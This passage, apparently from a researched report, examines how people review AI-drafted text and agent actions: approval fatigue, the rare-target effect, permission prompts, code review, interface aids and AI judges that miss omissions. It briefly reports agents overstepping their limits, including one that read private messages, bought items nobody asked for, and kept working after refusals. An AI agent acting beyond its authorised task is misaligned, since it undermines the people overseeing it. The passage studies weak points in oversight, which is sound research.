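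Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance, while few measure scepticism or verification directly, so researchers often have to guess why people accept fewer wrong answers after a change to the software. Few studies directly examine AI advisers in real organisations, and most of the evidence comes from search tasks, quizzes and simulated advice. The review found fairly consistently that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers by making checking easier, whereas explanations on their own can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Explanations may have had this effect on the CSIRO participants who accepted about 60% of wrong answers. Sources help only if people read them critically, as the dermatology study illustrates.

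Surveys can show why people don't check AI output, although they depend on people describing their own habits accurately. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. About a quarter checked rarely or never. Some of them had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool. One person said they used AI to be quick and that checking was "an extra step".

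Ryser and colleagues cite a less reassuring figure from a worldwide survey, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Both results can be true, because someone who checks "sometimes" relies on unchecked output the rest of the time. Neither survey can show whether people checked a particular draft, which is what matters for an approval step.

In the American survey, 11% of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This approach saves time if errors look odd, but Kelley and colleagues point out that people may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot.

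Experiencing errors doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries, most of whom used language models at least weekly. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some trusted an answer if a mistake wouldn't matter and distrusted it if it would. That may serve a reviewer who knows what is at stake. But an agent may consider a resolution note unimportant because the ticket is closed, unaware that the software will use it to draft replies to other customers.

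### Good drafts that people ignore

Reviewers also ignore drafts that would have helped them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City handled patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. A language model drafted a reply to every message, and the staff used 19.4% of the drafts. That figure probably covers only the messages they answered, because they left 80% of all messages unanswered. If it covered every message, they would have used nearly every draft they could, but the researchers describe usage as low.

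Changes to the model's instructions raised usage from 12% to 20%, so draft quality must have been part of the problem. Staff preferred short, informative drafts, though physicians wanted them even shorter and support staff wanted more empathy. The model also drafted replies to messages that needed none, which gave staff more to read for no benefit. Even so, the drafts reduced the time to answer a message by about 7%, although staff needed slightly more steps.

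The New York data, like the figures for incident.io's suggested summaries, don't show how many of the unused drafts were correct. The dermatology study is more informative because its researchers knew the right answers and could see physicians reject correct advice. A randomised trial that *AI Consilium* describes also suggests that doctors neglect correct advice. Doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own, so the doctors who had it can't have made full use of it.

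Experts defer less to suggestions, but they sometimes benefit less from good ones. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave a correct rating less than half the time. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists, who may already have known the information it could provide. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

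The closest evidence from on-call work concerns commands, not written text. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Six engineers from one on-call team evaluated it, and according to the paper, engineers verify each proposed command before they run it. Engineers who check every command may not check every sentence, because a bad command can make an outage worse within seconds and whoever ran it will know, while a wrong sentence in a status update may cause no visible trouble for hours, and then for somebody else. The six engineers were also assessing a tool from their own organisation, which may have made them more positive about it.

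Feeling accountable for the result seems to help, but a manager may not be able to create that feeling on demand. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be held accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The second finding is only a correlation, since careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that putting a reviewer's name on every approved update will be enough to make them read it more carefully.

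A team can both neglect drafts and over-rely on them, because deciding whether to use a draft is different from deciding whether to check it. Suppose a service desk's software drafts replies to 100 tickets, and ten of the drafts are wrong. The agents discard 80 because they are too long or in the wrong tone, and use the other 20. If length and tone are unrelated to accuracy, the agents will have discarded about 72 correct drafts and kept about two wrong ones, which they may then send without checking. A manager who sees a usage rate of 20% might conclude that the agents are too sceptical to accept a wrong draft, although they weren't judging accuracy.

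The agents who reject good drafts may not be the same people who approve wrong ones. An agent who once sent a customer a false answer may now ignore nearly every draft, while a new colleague who doesn't know the product accepts nearly all of them. Their combined acceptance rate of about 50% would look balanced. Telling both agents to trust the AI less could lead the cautious one to reject even more good drafts, and the new colleague would still not know enough about the product to recognise a wrong one.

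## What happens when people approve many drafts

A service-desk agent may approve more than a hundred drafts in a shift and read the last one less carefully than the first. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests is called approval fatigue. It can come from tiredness, from seeing the same prompt too often, or from no longer expecting to find an error.

### How long the checking takes

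Suppose an agent approves 120 drafts in an eight-hour shift and spends 45 seconds on each. That takes 90 minutes, almost a fifth of the shift. The CSIRO participants needed about 45 seconds for a single answer, so if each draft contains three claims and each claim takes that long to check, the total rises to four and a half hours. Few service desks could spare that much time, so agents will probably skim most drafts or check only one claim in each.

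During an outage there are fewer drafts but much less time to check them. Ninety minutes of checking would have taken up most of the incident at Meta. Suppose an outage at the payment company lasts an hour. The software suggests a new summary after each of six updates, and the communications lead also has to approve four messages for staff and two for customers. At 45 seconds per claim, checking these 12 drafts takes nine minutes if each contains one claim, or 27 minutes if each contains three. The drafts also tend to arrive just after something has changed, when the lead is busy finding out what happened.

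### Repetition, time and rarity

Three separate effects can make people less careful over a day of approvals:

| Effect | What causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same prompt again and again | An agent clicks "Approve" before reading the reply |
| Declining vigilance | Watching for a long time without a break | An agent finds fewer errors in the second half of a backlog |
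| Rare-target effect | Errors that seldom occur | An agent expects the draft to be right and stops looking early |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on security warnings showing that repeated exposure can reduce people's attention. This habituation doesn't require tiredness, so a service desk agent may approve a draft without reading it even first thing in the morning. Drafts vary more than warnings do, but the window, the button and often the opening sentence are the same each time.

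Research on vigilance began with the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who set out in 1943 to learn why British radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He found that people detected fewer brief signals after the first half hour of watching. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

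Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or less willing to report a signal they are unsure about. They may also stop looking for a while. Similarly, a reviewer could fail to recognise that a time in a draft is wrong, doubt it but approve it anyway, or scroll past the sentence while thinking about something else.

A draft stays on the screen until the reviewer acts, unlike a radar signal, which can disappear before anyone notices it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, in which experts examine each image for as long as they choose. Service-desk agents also switch between drafts, phone calls and other work, which probably gives them some of the benefit of a break. Declining vigilance is therefore more of a concern for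 someone clearing a backlog in one sitting, such as an editor with 80 knowledge articles to approve.

### When wrong drafts become rare

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the original experiment on rare targets. People looked for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

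Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases as a single set in which half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in this set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among others who overlook rare targets, and calls the effect stubborn.

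One explanation for missing rare targets, summarised by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people become less ready to report a target and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. Both could happen at an approval step. An agent who expects the next reply to be correct may read only its first paragraph, or read all of it while planning the next phone call.

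A particular type of error can be rare even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, reviewers who often correct wrong times in drafts may overlook the one update in a thousand that names the wrong customer.

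Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and students knew this in advance, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed more than the average student did.

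If three reviewers each have a probability *p* of being right, and their answers are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. For example, three reviewers who each notice 40% of wrong drafts would reject only 35% of them by majority vote. If one objection were enough to stop a draft, they would catch 78%, or fewer if they tend to overlook the same errors. They would also stop more correct drafts.

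None of these experiments tested people reading incident updates, so the size of the effect on draft approval is unknown. If the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found also applied to 1,000 drafts, reviewers would miss 35 wrong drafts when 500 were wrong, and three when ten were wrong. Readers would still see fewer errors with the better model, even though reviewers caught a smaller share.

Checking would also become less productive. Reviewing 1,000 drafts at 45 seconds each takes 12.5 hours. If reviewers find seven errors in that time, they spend about 107 minutes reading for each one. A team might reasonably accept spending that much time on messages to customers but not on internal notes.

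When a tool gets only 1% of its drafts wrong, people probably catch a smaller share of the errors than they did in experiments where errors were common, such as the one at CSIRO.

### Permission requests in software work

Researchers have studied repeated approvals most closely among people who use coding agents, which write and run code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions as they come up. Asking an agent to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. Users can avoid some by choosing "always allow".

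Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. People checked riskier requests more carefully. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Trust and time pressure reduced scrutiny. Some interviewees paid less attention after an agent had performed well several times, and one described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

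A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect this is an underestimate because people were judging their own behaviour. Two other answers support that suspicion, as 70% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 93% of its prompts. This rate alone can't show that people are fatigued, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. It also doesn't show that users want the software to approve such requests for them. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since people may click "allow" out of habit, exhaustion or a need to finish their work.

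The same warning applies to drafting tools that use past clicks to decide what to post automatically, as incident.io considered doing with its suggested summaries. If agents approve 50 refund replies without reading them, such a tool could use those approvals as grounds to post the next one without review.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment on what people approved when an agent exceeded its instructions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant.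 The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests beyond the task that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In the group with its own rules, the agent carried out 148 actions beyond its task, and participants had explicitly approved 133 of them. Most of the rules required the agent to ask first, which only postponed the decision. Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, in 24 of the 56 cases where a rule required their approval for such an action.

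The three groups' approval rates are not fully comparable, because participants with their own rules saw only the requests they had chosen to decide individually. But fatigue does not easily explain the results. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of the excessive requests, and its members spent an average of only 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Automation bias or a plausible request could lead to a wrong approval long before a reviewer gets tired.

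Part of the 40% also comes from a single request. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Excluding that call, the group approved about 32% of the excessive requests. Participants may well have considered the call useful, and nothing they approved had real consequences. A reviewer might similarly accept a draft that offers a customer a follow-up call the service desk never agreed to make.

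Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of harm and security flaws involving agents' misuse of file access. They concluded that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the cause was automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

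When users turn prompts off because of fatigue, they remove the approval step, so more careful reading wouldn't help. Many of these users had to choose between constant interruption and no control. The reports can't show how often approvals fail, because people rarely write about a prompt that worked.

### Approving a command and approving a text

Approving a command means deciding whether an agent may do something. Reviewers of a draft mainly decide whether it is true, so they need to see different information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an approval prompt for running a file called "setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the user can't judge its effect from the prompt. A draft usually shows the text that readers will see, but not the evidence for it.

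Users can also recognise some dangerous commands by their form. Of the people who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 98% were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights. Drafts contain fewer such clues. For example, "We have emailed customers" looks as harmless as "We are investigating".

People tend to discover the effects of a bad command sooner than those of bad text. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately. The share is probably lower for agents in general, because people can only report damage that someone has noticed. Feedback reduced the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, so the lack of quick feedback on text may be one reason to worry about long runs of text approvals.

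Rejecting a command also has different consequences from rejecting a draft. An agent that can't run one command may try another, and one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed saw an agent keep working without asking after several refusals. When reviewers reject a draft, they often have to write the message themselves, which is hardest to face at the end of a shift.

### Reviews of AI-written code

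Code review resembles draft approval more closely, because a reviewer reads what another person or a model has written before it becomes part of the project. Developers submit a change as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it before somebody merges it into the existing code.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that people merge AI-co-authored changes faster and with fewer comments, a finding Salerno and colleagues cite. It compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged changes, 79% of those by a person working with AI had received no comment or review from anyone else on the project, compared with 20% of those by people alone.

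The gap was widest for people who had no earlier code in the project. Their merged AI-assisted changes received an average of 0.18 comments and took about four hours to merge. Comparable changes written without AI received an average of 2.99 comments and took almost four days.

This doesn't show that colleagues reviewed the AI-assisted changes worse. Gao and colleagues did not test the quality of the code, and they suspect that people used AI for easier tasks. Submitters may also have checked their changes carefully beforehand without leaving a record. Reviewers didn't ignore AI-written code in general, either. Merged changes submitted by automated accounts received an average of 3.25 comments, and fewer than 2% had no human feedback.

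*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same data but compared AI agents' changes with human ones in a different selection of projects. In projects with both, 71% of the AI changes and 65% of the human ones received some review. Among the reviewed changes, people did the review without any AI involvement for 8% of the AI changes and 25% of the human ones. But people often reviewed alongside an AI. According to the published counts, at least one person helped review about 30% of all AI changes and 31% of all human ones.

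People who took part in reviews weren't always checking the code. About a quarter of the human comments on AI changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human changes. Duma and colleagues therefore caution against using review counts to measure human oversight. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. That result is in the opposite direction from the finding by Gao and colleagues, though it uses a different measure.

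To see whether individual reviewers change with experience, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code over seven months in *Habituation at the Gate*. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Over the same span, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

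Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. Their median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes waiting in a queue. They consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation for the overall pattern.

The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best. Yu and colleagues compared four agents, all of which received updates during 2025, and had no measure of whether the code improved. They treat the fall in comments as a sign of less scrutiny, but reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Better code could therefore lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if people read it just as carefully.

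A service desk would also have difficulty interpreting its own approval log. If agents accept 80% of drafts in January and 95% in June, the model may have improved, the agents may have stopped reading the drafts, or both.

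## What helps reviewers find errors

In the experiments described so far, urging people to pay attention did little, and training had limited effects. A tool can instead make the evidence easier to reach, show the reviewer a question before they accept a draft, or use another program to check it for errors first. All of these take some of the reviewer's time, and some make people more confident in a draft without making them better at judging it.

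### Links, fields and marks of doubt

A source link connects a sentence in a draft to the message it is based on. In the payment incident, the communications lead could click on "a database failover caused the failures" to open Priya's message from 14:02 instead of scrolling to find it.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes checking with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If a draft contains an error that takes *a* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

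1 − e^(−*t*/*a*)

If the lead has two minutes to check a draft and the error takes five minutes to find on average, the lead has a 33% chance of finding it in time. If links cut the average to two minutes, the chance rises to 63%. These figures assume that the lead searches steadily for the full two minutes, which people often don't do. Lijo's model also predicts that easier checking lets fewer errors through, while more accurate AI drafting mostly saves checking time until errors become too rare to be worth looking for. Lijo did not test this prediction.

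Links to source messages should help most with distortions, because reviewers can often spot one by checking a single message. A missing link can alert them to a fabrication. But if the software has to link every sentence to a source, it will link a fabricated one to something loosely related, such as a message in which somebody asks whether customers know, and reviewers will lose that warning. An omission has no sentence to link from, but the tool could highlight messages in the channel that the draft doesn't use.

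A link should also open the original text rather than the model's account of it. In a CSIRO study, people given passages from the source accepted far fewer wrong answers than people given an AI explanation.

Separate fields for impact, cause and next steps make some gaps visible. An empty "Cause" field is easier to notice than a missing cause in a paragraph, which can read as complete without it. This works only if the software allows fields to stay empty, as incident.io's developers decided for everything except the problem itself. It also works only when the missing information has its own field. If a summary left out the stuck refunds, the "Impact" field would not be empty, because it would already contain the failing payments.

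A mark such as "unconfirmed" shows the reviewer where to look first. But the model that wrote the draft usually places the marks too, and it is unlikely to mark someone's guess that it has mistaken for a fact. Marking some sentences may also make the unmarked ones look more certain than they would in a draft with no marks.

### Three studies at Microsoft

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of these aids, three small studies with employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

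In the first study, 12 people supervised the agent on three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together failed in one of nine to add the right pizza to a shopping cart, in five of ten to collect all the tuna recipes on a website, and in ten of twelve to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

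Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions. The second was a written explanation with underlined phrases that opened highlighted screenshots, like a draft with source links. The third listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, also with links to screenshots. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the displays to judge finished answers.

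| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, and some were reassured by the evidence for every point. Others opened only one of several screenshots. One participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence.

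For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising elements in one interface. It linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted text and screenshots, and marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface, with about five minutes for each.

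| | Ordinary record | New interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more counts as large. With so few participants, only the last effect can be distinguished from zero, and only barely. People seem to have worked faster with the new interface and were more confident when they were wrong, but the researchers found no meaningful gain in accuracy.

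In this sample, the new interface did not help participants detect wrong answers. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary record and 11 of 24 with the new interface, so they detected 54% either way. The small gain in accuracy came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks raised participants' confidence. They had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, while the error was elsewhere in the process.

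Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the differences in the results. A responder can't rerun an outage, so good links may matter more in an incident channel than they did here, but the study can't confirm this. It also tested all the aids together, so it can't show whether the links helped while the ticks did harm.

### Making reviewers think before they accept

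A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think about a problem before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, for example by having a doctor name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw each suggestion with an explanation straight away. In the forcing versions, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

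When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The forcing versions reduced this to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people with AI did about equally well with and without forcing, and better than people without AI.

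Participants rated the forcing versions, which made them click, wait or choose first, as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three. Participants who trusted a version more also followed its wrong suggestions more often, which is a reason not to choose an approval screen by asking reviewers which one they trust. To choose first on an incident update, the lead would note what readers need to know and only then see the draft. That takes longer than a click, but it gives the lead something to compare the draft with, and only this version could help with omissions.

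### Questions about assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer texts. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans the AI had followed for five tasks, including council minutes and a news summary. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or wrong step, that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the text was, answered questions that depended on their group, then rated the text again and wrote feedback.

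One group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. Another group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth was given none. The researchers counted participants as over-relying on the AI if they gave feedback accepting a draft that contained an error.

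| Result | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Less over-reliance with assumption questions than with what-if questions | *V* = 0.19 |
| More accurate feedback with assumption questions than with what-if questions | *V* = 0.12 |
| More people changed their rating with assumption questions than with none | *V* = 0.12 |
| Both sets together rated more helpful than assumption questions alone | *r* = 0.17 |
| Both sets together rated more demanding than assumption questions alone | *r* = 0.12 |

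On these scales, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so all of the effects are small. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, the group with assumption questions did not over-rely significantly less than the group with no questions. The clear difference was between the assumption group and the what-if group, which over-relied the most. The what-if questions may have increased over-reliance, and the assumption questions may have done little to reduce it.

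An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated accuracy at 33% with assumption questions, 42% with both sets, 52% with none and 58% with what-if questions. This order is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, although the researchers describe the two results as consistent. The adjusted results also reverse which tasks people found hard. A likely explanation is that the calculation counted wrong judgments as right ones. If so, the adjusted results would support using the assumption questions, even over no questions. If the figures are correct as printed, the assumption questions made people less accurate. Until the researchers clear this up, a team shouldn't add assumption questions to its tool based on this experiment alone.

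Online participants rated the version with both sets of questions most helpful, although it reduced over-reliance no more than the assumption questions alone did. Each participant saw only one version, so the ratings aren't a direct comparison. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second set of questions demands more thought without helping people find basic problems, and may divide their attention too much. People may also judge an aid by how hard it makes them think. In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumption questions, the what-if questions and no questions. Six preferred the assumption questions, four the what-if questions and one neither.

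The interviews also show that people answered such questions by going back to source material they had skipped or skimmed. One person who hadn't known how to begin checking a draft returned to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source. A question could therefore be useful just because it sends a reviewer back to the incident channel. But participants answered these questions for an hour at most, and a service-desk agent who sees the same question a hundred times a day may learn to pick the first answer on the list.

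### Programs that check the draft

A second language model, often called an AI judge, can compare a draft with the source record and flag problems before the reviewer sees the draft. Boredom doesn't affect it, and it can read a whole incident channel in seconds, so it seems well suited to finding the omissions that reviewers have least time to look for.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI judges are worst at catching omissions. They took transcripts of medical consultations with accurate notes, and made copies of the notes with one known error each. In 293 copies a fact from the consultation was missing, and in 202 something was added or changed. They then had eight versions of a judge score the notes.

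The judges scored the faulty copy lower than the accurate note in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted. Chance would give 50%. In real use there is no accurate copy to compare with, and the judges did worse without one. The strongest of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

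According to the researchers, an omission is harder to catch because, unlike a false sentence, it gives the judge nothing to point to. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times and combining the scores made little difference. Splitting the task into two steps worked better. The model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. This replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note record the allergy?"

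| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Accurate notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact list, flags missing critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. The separate fact list found fewer but showed which fact was missing, while the long prompt gave only a score. When Fox and colleagues widened the fact-list method to flag less important facts too, it caught 59% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones, because good notes leave minor things out. Both methods nearly always failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. An incident report, for example, might leave the refunds out of its summary but mention them in a list of follow-up tasks.

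A threshold that works in a test may also fail on a team's own records. The long prompt flagged every note that scored below 10 out of 10, and most accurate notes in the test scored exactly 10. On notes from commercial products, the same rule would have flagged about 44% of those in which a panel had found no fault.

People don't seem to have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them. The doctors caught only between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but if the pattern holds for incident drafts, it would make sense for software to check the statements while the reviewer concentrates on what is missing.

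### A hundred planted errors

The same weakness appears in AI review of scientific papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text, then had language models and two commercial reviewing tools check the papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

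The checkers saw only the altered papers, so they could find an omission only if they knew what a psychology paper should contain. Omissions in an incident update should be easier to find by comparing it with the incident's channel, because the channel contains the missing fact. Litvak ran the systems in March and June 2026, and newer systems may do better.

Litvak did not measure how many of the systems' comments were wrong. The best system made 512 comments, about seven for each planted error it caught. The eleven set-ups in the published ranking made 3,641 in total, or 364 per paper. Some will be duplicates and others may point out real faults in the original papers, but someone has to read them. A reviewer with two minutes to approve an update can't read ten comments carefully.

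A reviewer also has to look at the evidence. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures for three companies. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo gave it 25 briefs with one wrong figure each and varied how many lookups it could make.

| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
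| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without lookups, the model couldn't tell wrong figures from right ones. With one lookup, it caught about a third of the wrong figures, because it was good at guessing which line to check. With nine, enough to check every figure, it caught them all. Vendors that advertise "AI-verified" drafts should therefore state what the checker read.

### Why more checkers add less than expected

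Using several AI checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes, as with human reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

The paper expresses the result as an effective number of judges. With *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is

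*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the nine judges, the correlation *r* was 0.391, so the panel provided about as much independent evidence as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, judges. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

Choosing more varied models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict from them is much weaker evidence than ten separate opinions. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove the shared errors, although judges built on different models had less similar errors than two judges that differed only in their seed.

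In Litvak's study, by contrast, pooling raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, because an error counted as caught if any system mentioned it. A single system could add to the total by finding errors the others missed, whereas in a majority vote the others would have outvoted it. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A team that wants a second checker should therefore pick one that finds different errors, or give it a different job, such as looking only for omissions. It should also let either checker raise a flag, provided that reviewers can cope with the false alarms.

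### When a check makes people check less

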